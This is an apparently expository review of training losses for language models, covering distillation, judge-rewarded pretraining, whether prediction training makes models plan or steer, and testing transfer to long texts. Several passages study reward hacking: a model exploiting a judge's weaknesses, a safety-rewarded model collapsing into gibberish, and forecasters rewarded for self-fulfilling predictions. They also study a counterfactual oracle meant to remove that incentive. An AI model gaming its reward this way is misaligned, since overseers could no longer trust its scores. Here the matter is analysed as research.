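The teacher determines what properties the long text acquires, and a high test score does not by itself make a teacher good. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it towards its own earlier version, which erased all the gains. When they instead used a larger teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level. The loss rewards writing like the teacher, and the two teachers wrote alike despite their different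 scores. The share of likely tokens that student and teacher had in common rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones.

The teacher can also be the same model with extra information. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the teacher is given context that the student lacks, and the student learns to write as if it had that context. A trainer could supply a style guide or a list of facts this way. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes using several specialist teachers, with a program that sends each prompt to the teacher for its subject.

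A teacher can score an unfinished text, so Thinking Machines Lab recommends training on short or partial continuations to save computation, but a model trained on these gets no practice at later positions. Li, Zuo and colleagues report that in longer continuations the teacher's scores become less reliable deeper into the text, and that training instability begins at the later tokens and spreads backwards. They question whether the method can scale to long texts at all. The scores may become less reliable because thousands of tokens of the student's writing are as unfamiliar to the teacher as the student's own mistakes once were to the student.

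### Contrasting real continuations with false ones

A trainer without a teacher can still compare whole continuations, using the human one as the good example. Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, pair each real continuation with several false ones, called negatives. For each continuation, let r be the probability the model gives it divided by the probability a frozen earlier copy gives it. The loss is

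−log [r₁^β / (r₁^β + r₂^β + ... + r_K^β)],

where r₁ belongs to the real continuation and the others to the negatives. With 11 negatives, the loss starts at log 12, or 2.48, and falls as the model makes the real continuation more likely relative to the rest. No person has to label anything.

The researchers made negatives in four ways: continuations written by the model, continuations taken from other documents, real continuations with 15% of the tokens resampled, and real continuations cut short. They also ranked the negatives automatically by similarity to the real text and adapted the loss to use the ranking. Even the model-written negatives are generated only once, before training, so this method takes less compute than on-policy training, but the negatives don't reflect later changes in the model.

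The choice of negatives and β determines what the loss rewards. If the frozen copy writes the negatives and β is 1, a short calculation shows that the unranked loss is lowest when the model matches the human distribution. With β = 5, the value the researchers used, the optimum is proportional to (frozen copy)^0.8 × (human)^0.2, so it stays close to the frozen copy. With negatives from other documents, the loss instead rewards how well a continuation fits its own opening.

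The formula also gives a weaker training signal as texts get longer. Suppose the model raises the log probability of the real text by 0.001 per token and lowers that of each of 11 negatives by the same amount. With 10-token texts, the loss only falls from 2.48 to 2.39. With 1,000-token texts, it falls to 0.0005, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Long negatives therefore have to be very close to the real text to be useful.

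Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 7,500 instructions with human responses. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared the models' answers with the human ones, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. Here the rejected texts were deliberately unhelpful answers from GPT-3.5.

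| Training | GPT-2 XL | OpenLlama-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| Contrastive, model-written negatives | – | 56.0 |
| Contrastive, model-written negatives with ranking | 50.6 | 64.3 |
| DPO | 38.3 | 55.5 |
| Scheduled sampling (a parallel version) | 8.6 | 27.0 |

More than half of OpenLlama's gain came from the ranking. Scheduled sampling did very badly, as one would expect from Huszár's argument. However, the researchers replaced half of all tokens, and replacing fewer might have done less damage.

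The results were weaker on Wikipedia articles, where the model received the first 15% of a text and wrote the rest. The model trained with log loss won 50.8% of comparisons with the human continuation, and the model trained contrastively won 45.5%. Averaging the two models' parameters, with 90% of the weight on the log loss model, raised the win rate to 53.8%. This was the best of several mixtures, and the 3-point gain over log loss could be chance if the researchers again judged 1,000 samples. Even without averaging, the contrastive model scored higher than the log loss model on MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text (0.61 against 0.52).

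### Self-Improving Pretraining

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) takes on-policy training further into pretraining with a method called Self-Improving Pretraining. The method splits each ordinary document at some point into the text so far and the next 128 tokens. The model being trained writes up to 16 continuations of the text so far, each 128 tokens long. A stronger, fully trained model acts as judge and compares them, together with the original continuation in some experiments and a rewritten version in others. The rewrite is useful when the text so far is abusive, because it shows how to continue such a text safely.

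The judge compares candidates in pairs for quality, and a candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. For safety and factuality, the judge rates each candidate separately, and the program adds this rating to the quality score. In the main experiments, a DPO update then raises the probability of the highest-scoring candidate relative to the lowest-scoring one. The original or rewritten text usually wins early in training, but the model's own attempts win more often as training continues.

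The trained model had 1.4 billion parameters. The judge was either GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for judging. The table shows the gains when Tan and colleagues continued training an existing model.

| Goal of training | Measure | Original model | More next-token training | Self-Improving Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | wins against the original (%) | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
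| Factuality | average over five tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | average over five tests | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

Tan and colleagues summarise the last two rows as relative improvements of 36.2% and 18.5% over the original model. Average scores on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests also rose, from 47.6 to 50.8 when the goal was quality. Training for safety did not improve factuality, nor did training for factuality improve safety, so a trainer who wants both has to reward both.

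They also trained models from scratch, using one attempt per passage and log loss on whichever candidate the judge preferred. These models won 32.4% of quality comparisons against the original model, compared with 1.3% for ordinary next-token training on the same data. Their safety score was 97.5, compared with 85.2.

All the quality comparisons used continuations of 128 tokens (about five sentences), the same length as in training. The models generated text greedily, which often causes small base models to fall into loops. The separate coherence test, which emphasized repetition, gave a win rate of 87.9%, so much of the gain in quality may come from avoiding loops.

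Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than next-token training. For each 128-token passage, the model writes 2,048 tokens and the judge makes up to 120 comparisons. A run of 2,000 updates used 64 GPUs. If each update covered 256 passages, the run processed about 66 million tokens of continuations, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens would take about 150,000 such runs. Comparing every candidate with a single reference instead of with one another would take less computation, but it lowered the win rate in the safety experiments from 73.6% to 59.6%.

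### Which parts of the method produced the gains

The safety experiments included several simpler versions. Quality is again the win rate against the original model.

| Training | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| Log loss on rewritten continuations | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Log loss on one of the model's own attempts | 2.0 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
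| Log loss on the judge's choice of original, rewrite or attempt | 50.1 | 51.1 | 84.6 |
| DPO, 16 attempts only | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| DPO, 16 attempts and the original | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

Rewriting the training data and keeping log loss gave about two thirds of the safety gain without a judge, but did little for quality. Quality improved substantially only when the model learned by comparing good and bad continuations. Once the model had 16 attempts to compare, the human continuation added only 2.5 points on ordinary openings, so most of the quality gain came from optimising the judge's score.

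Rewarding safety alone would risk producing a model that writes gibberish. The model with the highest safety score had collapsed after training on its own unjudged attempts. It wrote meaningless strings of words or symbols, which scored as safe because they are harmless. The from-scratch baseline had a milder version of the same problem. Its safety score was 8 points higher than the original model's, but its writing lost nearly every comparison.

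### What is lost when a judge sets the target

On-policy distillation replaces human text with a teacher's probabilities as the training target, and a student that matched them exactly would have its teacher's uncertainty and variety. A judge's score doesn't give the model a distribution to match. Suppose people continue a text with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and a judge gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.5. A model that maximizes its average score will write "yes" every time, and its probabilities will no longer predict what people write.

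Trainers usually add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, and DPO has one built in. The optimal probability of each continuation is then proportional to its earlier probability times e^(score/β), the same weighting as in reward-weighted regression. With β = 0.1, "yes" gets 86%. That preserves some variety, but the 86% reflects the judge's scores as well as how often people write "yes". The main results of Tan and colleagues do not include log loss on human text or a comparison of several samples from the same opening, so they do not show how much calibration or variety the models lost.

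A judge is also easier to exploit than log loss, because a high score may reflect a weakness in the judge, while a model can lower log loss on new human text only by predicting it better. Before Tan and colleagues trained their Llama judge, it tended to score continuations that felt complete higher than ones that fitted the context. Their factuality judge counts only false statements, not off-topic ones, so a vague continuation could do well on that part of the reward.

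In the main quality experiment, GPT-OSS-120B judged the model with the same instructions in training and evaluation, which could hide this kind of exploitation. In a comparison with eight attempts per passage, evaluated by GPT-OSS-120B, the model won 84.3% of the time when GPT-OSS-120B had also been the training judge and 72.1% when Llama had been. Some of this 12-point difference may be due to GPT-OSS-120B being a better judge, and the rest to the model learning that judge's particular preferences. The 22-point gain over an even 50% after training with Llama did carry over to GPT-OSS-120B. For factuality, scores also rose on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the other.

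### Rewards from predicting existing text

A model can be rewarded for writing text that helps it predict a real continuation. For example, it might write a plan for the next chapter of a novel. The reward is the log probability of the real chapter given the plan and the story so far, minus its log probability given the story alone. Gurung and Lapata proposed a reward of this kind for fiction in 2025. If a plan lowers the log loss on a 3,000-token chapter from 2.50 to 2.48 nats per token, the total reward is 60 nats. The reward depends on the whole chapter and needs no judge, and the model cannot raise it by writing a chapter that merely looks good.

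The model writes the plan from the story so far, so the plan contains no new information about what the author did next. Under log loss, a perfect predictor would gain nothing from it on average. Real models can gain, because writing a plan gives them more computation to work things out before they predict. This reward therefore favours plans that help the model reason about the story.

The reward does not favour bold plans where the story is open. Suppose an author could have continued in ten equally likely ways, and a plan leads the model to give one of them a 90% probability and divide the remaining 10% equally among the others. The plan is right one time in ten, and its average reward is −1.76 nats. A plan that left all ten open would score 0, although a writer eventually has to choose one.

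Tan and colleagues cite several methods from 2025 that use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning before it predicts the next token or the next few tokens. A reward equal to the log probability of the actual token is a proper scoring rule, but a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise amounts to the improper "one minus the probability" loss described earlier. That reward trains the model to make the most likely guess every time.

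A second method from Tan and colleagues combines prediction with a judge. A teacher model first inserts short passages of reasoning into ordinary text, and an 8-billion-parameter model learns to imitate them. The smaller model then reads the start of a passage, writes some reasoning and predicts the rest. GPT-OSS-120B gives it a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the real text well enough. After a further stage of reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model averaged 38% on five maths and science tests, compared with 12% for a model that went straight to that stage. The judge has less freedom here because it compares each prediction with a real text, but a good continuation still gets no reward if it differs too much from that text.

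## Whether prediction training makes a model plan or steer its text

A reward for a whole continuation depends on where the text ends up. Log loss scores one token at a time, so it might seem to train a model that never looks past the next token. Researchers call such a model myopic, but they use the word for several properties, and people often run three claims together:

- the model computes ahead, working out something about later tokens while it processes the current one;
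- it trades accuracy, predicting the next token slightly worse so that it can predict later ones better;
- it steers, choosing words that make the rest of the text easier to predict.

Ordinary prediction training can lead a model to compute information for later tokens in advance, and to give up some accuracy on the current token to predict later ones better. It does not directly reward steering the text, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

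### What the gradient rewards

A transformer computes an internal state at each position in a text, and later positions read the earlier states through a mechanism called attention. Training follows the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the total loss. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, split the gradient by position. Let ℓ_j be the loss on the prediction at position j, and θ_i the parameters as the model uses them at position i. (The parameters are the same at every position, but one can count their effects separately.) The gradient is then the sum of

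∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

over all pairs with i ≤ j. A term with i = j improves a prediction through the computation at its own position. A term with i < j changes an earlier computation to help a later prediction.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, but the loss on "Austin" also sends a gradient back to the computation at "Texas", which rewards the model for looking up the capital there.

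The same terms can lead a model to predict the next token less accurately in order to predict later tokens better. Suppose its internal state has room for only one of two features. One would lower the loss on the next token by 0.02, and the other would lower the total loss on later tokens by 0.05. Training favours the second, so the next-token prediction is slightly worse than it would be with the first. A model with room for both features would not face this trade-off.

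Steering is different, because training does not reward a model for making later text easier to predict. Suppose that after some context, people write a predictable list half the time and a story the other half. The model's loss on the rest of the text is 10 nats if it is a list and 100 if it is a story, or 55 on average. A model that raised the probability of starting a list to 90% would write more lists and so produce text that is easier to predict. In training, though, half the texts would still be stories, so the average loss on the rest would still be 55 nats. Only the average loss on the first token would change, rising from 0.69 to 1.20 nats. The training signal does not reflect any effect that a prediction might have on what comes next, a property called consequence-blindness.

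### Training with the backward gradients blocked

To find out how much models prepare for later tokens, Wu and colleagues removed the terms with i < j, which they call myopic training. A model trained this way can still use its earlier states, but later losses have not shaped those states to be useful. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one.

They first built a task that needs preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. The easy method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add the sines up later, because computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network.

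With ordinary training, the model learned the easy method even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never used. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to do work that is irrelevant to its current prediction and will probably never be needed.

The effect was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

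| Model | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only on the present prediction, but reading the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats per token. The third row measures how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up on the current token to prepare for later ones. It gives up very little, since a model that could use another model's preparation predicted only 0.02 nats better. Wu and colleagues conclude that small language models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", features that help the current prediction and happen to help later ones too, rather than preparing deliberately, which they call "pre-caching".

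They repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the myopic versions had to replace whatever relied on pre-caching, and the larger ones may have had more to replace. Informal experiments at the AI company Conjecture also found a gap that grew with size, up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the researchers published no figures.

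*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a far larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training, so model size is not the only thing that matters. Rofin and colleagues' method also blocks more than Wu and colleagues' does, which may explain part of the difference. Attention uses learned weights to convert each earlier state into a form that later positions can read, and only Wu and colleagues let later predictions train those weights. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones, so the extra loss must come from something other than simple syntax.

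Rofin and colleagues also note that a model can compute a feature early even when training doesn't reward it for preparing. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so if a feature helps at one position, the model may also compute it where it is useless. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, parameter sharing and pre-caching together explained why the model kept track of squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next.

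They then studied the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The internal features most useful for guessing tokens up to five positions ahead tended to be those that mainly affected the prediction of the next token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The method examines only the finished model, so it cannot show how the features arose. All the language experiments with myopic training used 64-token passages, so none could have detected preparation for text several pages later.

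### Rhymes chosen in advance

Studies of trained models give more direct evidence of computing ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned rhyme affected the words before it. In 25 other poems, activating the feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although their tools may have missed some.

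In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states at the ends of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the model's internal state at a single token in a new poem. With Gemma 2 9B, this changed the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

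To test whether the middle of the line set up the rhyme, they deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did better than base models. Base models also showed the effect, so instruction tuning cannot be its only source.

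Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if it internally represents a later word and that representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the text leading up to it. They tested Qwen3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of cases that needed it. Strengthening the "accountant" features in prompts where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

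In couplets, however, they found that even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who tested models from the same family. But a model can write a line that favours a whole group of rhymes without having settled on a word, so a model that prepares only weakly might pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail the stricter one.

How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output token contained about the tokens that followed. With text from an artificial grammar, that information was mainly about the next few tokens. In a long path-finding task, the computation also contained information about much later tokens, whether the model was trained with a next-token or a multi-token loss.

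These findings suggest that models compute ahead, but they don't show that models give up accuracy on the next token to predict later ones better, or that they steer their text. Anticipating "accountant" helps a model predict "an", which is the next token. Poets choose words to fit a coming rhyme, so guessing the rhyme can help a model predict those words too.

### Why steering is hard to detect from outputs

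In 2022, two researchers tested for steering with over 1,000 prompts that told a model to choose option A or B with equal probability. In the test cases, one option contained insults or false claims and the other was harmless. They ran the prompts on base GPT-3 models and on four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably favoured the letter of the harmless option.

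The letters themselves are neutral, so the researchers first thought the models were avoiding the offensive text they would have to write next. They later realised that fine-tuning could simply have taught the models to avoid tokens found near insults, such as a letter A beside an insult in the prompt. They planned a second experiment comparing prompts that call for just the letter with prompts that call for repeating the whole option. If the models are steering, the effect should be stronger when they have to repeat the offensive text.

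A commenter objected that an accurate next-token predictor would show the same pattern if its prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive. A letter that leads to an insult is unlikely in such a dialogue, so the predictor would give it a low probability. The commenter argued that we should call the behaviour myopic in both cases or in neither. Another commenter pointed out that with a proper scoring rule, looking ahead does not change the optimum.

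The objections seem right that outputs alone can't show whether a model steers its text, because a model that has learned to steer and one that accurately imitates a careful writer can produce the same text. How a developer trained the model is better evidence. OpenAI trained most of these InstructGPT models on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human reviewers had given the top rating. Selecting whole outputs favours early words that lead to good endings, so some steering would not be surprising.

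The researchers also suggested a way to test whether a base model prefers text that is easy to predict. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data, and once it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long run of the letter "a". An accurate model would write the symbol after "this" 0.01% of the time. A model that steered towards predictable text would write it more often, because the run of letters that follows is easy to predict. Such cases are hard to find in a huge corpus, although a trainer could plant them.

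### How the choice of loss changes the incentives

| Training | Computing ahead | Trading next-token accuracy | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on existing text | rewarded | rewarded if capacity is limited | not rewarded |
| Log loss with myopic training | rewarded only if it helps the next token | not rewarded | not rewarded |
| Multi-token loss on existing text | rewarded directly for the next few tokens | rewarded more strongly | not rewarded |
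| On-policy distillation with the usual per-token update | rewarded | rewarded if capacity is limited | not rewarded |
| On-policy reward for the whole text | rewarded | no human next token to predict | rewarded |

Multi-token prediction rewards a model for computing ahead, but only over a short distance. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024) argues that it improves planning only within the tokens predicted together, which are at most eight. It can also worsen the tradeoff between predicting the next token and predicting later ones. Czinczoll and colleagues measure this tradeoff as an "anticipation cost", which is how much next-token prediction worsens divided by how much prediction of later tokens improves. For the learned-summary and DeepSeek-style methods, this ratio was about a hundred times that of the best version of LightMTP. LightMTP's ratio also rose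 when the researchers pushed it to anticipate more.

A reward for the whole text can reverse the result in the example of lists and stories. Suppose a trainer rewarded the model for the log probability it gives to its own continuations. Starting a list 90% of the time would cut the average negative log probability of the rest of the text from 55 nats to 19, so training would encourage the change that log loss penalised. Rewarding the model with a judge's score similarly encourages it to steer toward text the judge prefers.

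### Self-fulfilling predictions and the counterfactual oracle

Steering matters most when a prediction can affect the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast, but a published forecast of 99% would start a panic and make failure 99% likely. A forecaster who publishes 20%, and leaves the chance at 20%, has an expected log loss of 0.50, while one who publishes 99% has an expected loss of 0.06. Scoring published forecasts by log loss therefore rewards the forecaster for causing the panic, even though log loss is a proper scoring rule when the forecast has no influence.

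Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. Most of the time, people read the oracle's prediction and never score it. On a few randomly chosen occasions, they leave it unread and score it against what happens. The oracle then scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, so in the example it would predict 20%.

Training on existing text gives the same incentive without the random choice. The author finished the passage before the model predicted it, so the prediction cannot have changed the passage. This still holds if the author used text from an earlier model, as long as the trainer does not score the current model on the effects of its own output. Reinforcement learning from human ratings does not meet this condition, because the model's own text determines the rating.

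People use language models to write new text, and a good score on existing text guarantees little about how a model will respond to an unusual prompt. Suppose one document in a million is a sound technical report with a certain opening, and a model wrongly gives another millionth of its probability to parodies with the same opening. This error adds at most about 0.000001 nats to the average loss per document, but a user who supplies that opening would get a parody half the time. Prompts close to the training data are safer, because the trainer can check the model on similar held-out texts.

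A model that ignores its own influence can still write manipulative text, because it will continue a manipulative speech just as it will repeat a false claim.

### When earlier models wrote the training text

The web now contains text written by models, which developers may collect for training. The prediction target then depends partly on earlier models' predictions. Suppose people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time. A first model learns this share exactly and writes 100 answers, and a second model learns only from those. The sample might contain 66 or 74 "yes" answers, and the second model will reproduce that share. If each new model trains on 100 answers from the last, these chance errors build up until one answer disappears. If p is the share of "yes" answers and variety is measured as p(1 − p), variety halves on average after about 69 generations. Adding fresh human answers each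 time pulls the share back towards 70%.

The drift is much faster if people choose which outputs to publish. If they are twice as likely to publish a "yes" answer as a "no" answer, the share of "yes" rises from 70% to 82%, 90% and 95% over three generations. The loop has the effect of a reward for "yes", although each model only fits its data and none steers. In other loops, no prediction is stable. For example, if each new training target is one more than the last model's prediction, the predictions rise forever.

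A more speculative problem arises if a model can detect that copies of itself wrote the text it is predicting. Suppose the copies answer "yes" exactly as often as the model predicts. A prediction of 70% "yes" would then be correct, with an expected loss of 0.61, but a prediction of 100% "yes" would also be correct, with a loss of 0. A model that treated the existing text as fixed would predict whatever its copies had written. A model that treated its own prediction as evidence about the copies' answers could lower its expected loss by predicting 100%. It would in effect be steering, even though no training step rewards it for influencing anything. Present models probably behave more like the first kind, because ordinary training adjusts them to text that is already fixed.

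One proposed remedy is to arrange models in layers. The first layer trains only on human text, and each later layer trains only on human text and the output of earlier layers. No model then has to predict itself or others in its own layer, and any chain of models predicting models ends at the first layer. Each model therefore has a single correct target. However, models in different layers may still reason alike, so the arrangement works best if each model can tell which layer it is in.

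Layering does not prevent drift. In the example of the 100 answers, every model already trains only on its predecessor, and the variety still disappears. The trainer would also need to know which model, if any, wrote each document, and web text rarely includes that information.

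## Testing whether short-text training carries over to long texts

Most of the experiments described so far scored texts of a few hundred tokens at most. A gain on texts this short may not carry over to texts of several thousand tokens, so a developer who wants sound reports of that length could choose the wrong loss by testing only on short texts.

### A misleading short test

Suppose a model trained with ordinary log loss has a constant 0.05% chance of making an error at each token, as in the earlier example of fabricated claims. A model trained with a new loss starts at 0.025%, but its error rate rises linearly to 0.1% at token 2,000. This might happen if the new loss made the model more accurate when the preceding text has no errors, but more likely to make further errors after a mistake.

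| Length of text | Error-free texts, log loss | Error-free texts, new loss | New model's error rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 90% | 94% | 0.033% |
| 1,000 tokens | 61% | 65% | 0.063% |
| 2,000 tokens | 37% | 29% | 0.100% |

The model trained with the new loss makes fewer total errors than the baseline over 200 tokens but more over 2,000. Its error rate passes the baseline's at about token 667, but its total stays lower until about token 1,333, so a test that counts all the errors in 1,000 tokens would still favour it. Counting errors in each stretch of text would reveal the problem sooner, because the new model already makes about a fifth more errors than the baseline between tokens 900 and 1,000.

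A low training loss does not rule out such a pattern because, as AISI pointed out, many models fit the same data but differ elsewhere. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from Bayesian statistics to show how training might settle on the wrong one. The most probable solution is the one with the lowest value of roughly nℓ + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity.

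For example, a simple rule might use only the last few hundred tokens, while a more complex one keeps track of the whole document. If the simple rule's loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is 50 lower, Bayesian inference favors it until n reaches about 670,000. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so the number is only an illustration. But for a similar reason, a model trained on few long documents might learn a rule that fails on them.

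### A fair comparison of two losses

A test that could show that a loss changed long texts would go roughly like this:

1. Train one model with each loss, using the same design, size, data and amount of computation, and the same number of attempts at finding good training settings.
2. Repeat the training with several random seeds for each loss.
3. Generate texts from the same prompts with the same sampling method, asking for several lengths, such as 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.
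4. Score each stretch of 200 tokens as well as the whole text.
5. Measure log loss on human text, and compare several texts from the same prompt to measure variety.

Some losses need more computation per update, so it can be impossible to give every model both equal data and equal computation. The tester can then run the comparison twice, once with equal data and once with equal computation. It also matters to request a separate text at each length rather than shortening a long one, because the first 200 tokens of a report are usually an introduction, while a 200-token answer has to be complete.

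In the example, a tester would need about 520 texts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 2,000 tokens, and about 700 at 200 tokens. But generating more texts would not show whether the loss or luck in training caused the difference. If the share of error-free texts varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, two models, one per loss, would typically differ by about 6 points by chance, so the 8-point gap at 2,000 tokens would be weak evidence that the loss matters. Training five models per loss would reduce the typical chance difference between the averages to about 2.5 points.

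Automatic checkers also make mistakes. If a text contains 100 true statements and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, fewer than 1% of such texts will pass. Counting errors in each stretch still works for comparing two models, provided the checker raises false alarms equally often for both.

The length of a model's texts can also vary widely. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that the output length of LongWriter-8B, a model fine-tuned for long texts, had a standard deviation of up to 103% of its mean. The tester therefore needs more than one text per prompt. Texts that end early can also distort the scores at later positions. If one model stops after 800 tokens on difficult prompts, only its texts on easier prompts contribute to its score at token 1,500. The tester should report what share of texts reached each position and compare the models there on prompts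 where both models' texts were long enough.

The variety check detects texts that become longer or cleaner by repeating themselves. In *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (2024), fine-tuning made the outputs of two models much longer, but the Llama model's outputs were often repetitive. A large rise in log loss on human text may mean that the model now gives too little probability to other plausible continuations, though hyperfitting showed that such a rise does not always make the generated texts worse.

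### Length limits learned in fine-tuning

Some of the clearest evidence on transfer concerns output length, and it comes from changing the training data rather than the loss. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and all reached their limit at around 2,000. They suspected that the cause was the fine-tuning data, which rarely contained longer answers. To test this, they fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a base model with 9 billion parameters, on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples, each with answers above a different length removed.

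| Longest answer allowed in training | Examples kept | Longest texts generated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

Pretraining had included much longer documents, so training on long texts did not carry over to writing long answers. Raising the limit on answer length from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only about 3,400 examples but doubled the length of the longest outputs. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since the three models shared a base model and a loss. But removing long answers also removes the kinds of request that need them, and the test used only eight instructions at each of four lengths.

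Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 long answers to the data. A program had GPT-4o plan each answer and write it paragraph by paragraph, and the results were 2,000 to 32,000 words long. In another version, they added 6,000 existing long texts from pretraining data and had a model write instructions to fit them. The table gives scores for length and quality, both out of 100. The length score is 0 if the text is less than a third of the requested length. GPT-4o judged quality, with instructions to ignore length.

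| Long texts added | Requests under 500 words (length / quality) | 2,000 to 4,000 words | Over 4,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 / 85 | 26 / 72 | 0 / 72 |
| Written paragraph by paragraph | 84 / 86 | 76 / 80 | 80 / 77 |
| Existing texts | 80 / 81 | 18 / 75 | 0 / 70 |

On requests under 500 words, the first two models perform almost identically, so a test with only short requests would have missed their difference. The quality scores for long requests are harder to interpret, because the model without long examples wrote much shorter texts. Most of the improvement in quality was in "Breadth and Depth", which a longer text can easily provide.

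The failure of the existing texts shows that long examples alone are not enough. Bai and colleagues attribute it to messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users. *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* found that two earlier datasets, including the one by Bai and colleagues, worked poorly in their original form, and attributes this to missing or unsuitable length requirements in the prompts. A model may need examples that pair long answers with requests for answers of that length.

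The requested length can also change which model scores higher. On requests for under 500 words, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 91 for length and 84 for quality, while LongWriter-8B, which Bai and colleagues trained from the same base model, scored 80 and 82. On requests for over 4,000 words, Meta's model scored 0 and 57, while LongWriter-8B scored 78 and 80. Meta's fine-tuning data and methods also differed in other ways, so the reversal cannot be attributed to LongWriter's long training examples alone.

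Later work also found that models pick up a typical output length from fine-tuning. In *π²* (2026), training on reasoning texts with a median of 1,480 tokens made several models write more, and one 4-billion-parameter model's outputs became similar in length to those of its much larger teacher. Some answers became needlessly long. *WritingBench* (2025), a set of writing tests, found that most models of the time stopped at about 3,000 tokens. Quality stayed fairly steady up to that length, but smaller models deteriorated more and produced repetitive text.

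Bai and colleagues also tested whether their long generated texts were coherent. They had two other models predict the tokens of about 100 generated texts longer than 8,192 tokens, and found that later tokens were easier to predict. They take this as a sign that later parts depend on earlier ones. Repetition would also make later tokens easier to predict, so the test needs a separate measure of repetition.

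### How to average the loss over short and long texts

*LongWriter* also makes a small change to the loss that directly affects long outputs, averaging it over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each answer first. Suppose a batch has a 200-token answer and a 10,000-token answer. Averaging within each answer and then across the two gives every token in the short answer a weight of 1/400 and every token in the long one 1/20,000, which is 50 times less. Averaging over all 10,200 tokens at once gives them equal weight.

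Bai and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the first kind of averaging led to worse results on tasks with long outputs, and they used the second. The comparison would be easy to repeat because it needs no new data and hardly any extra computation.

### Preference training on mostly short answers

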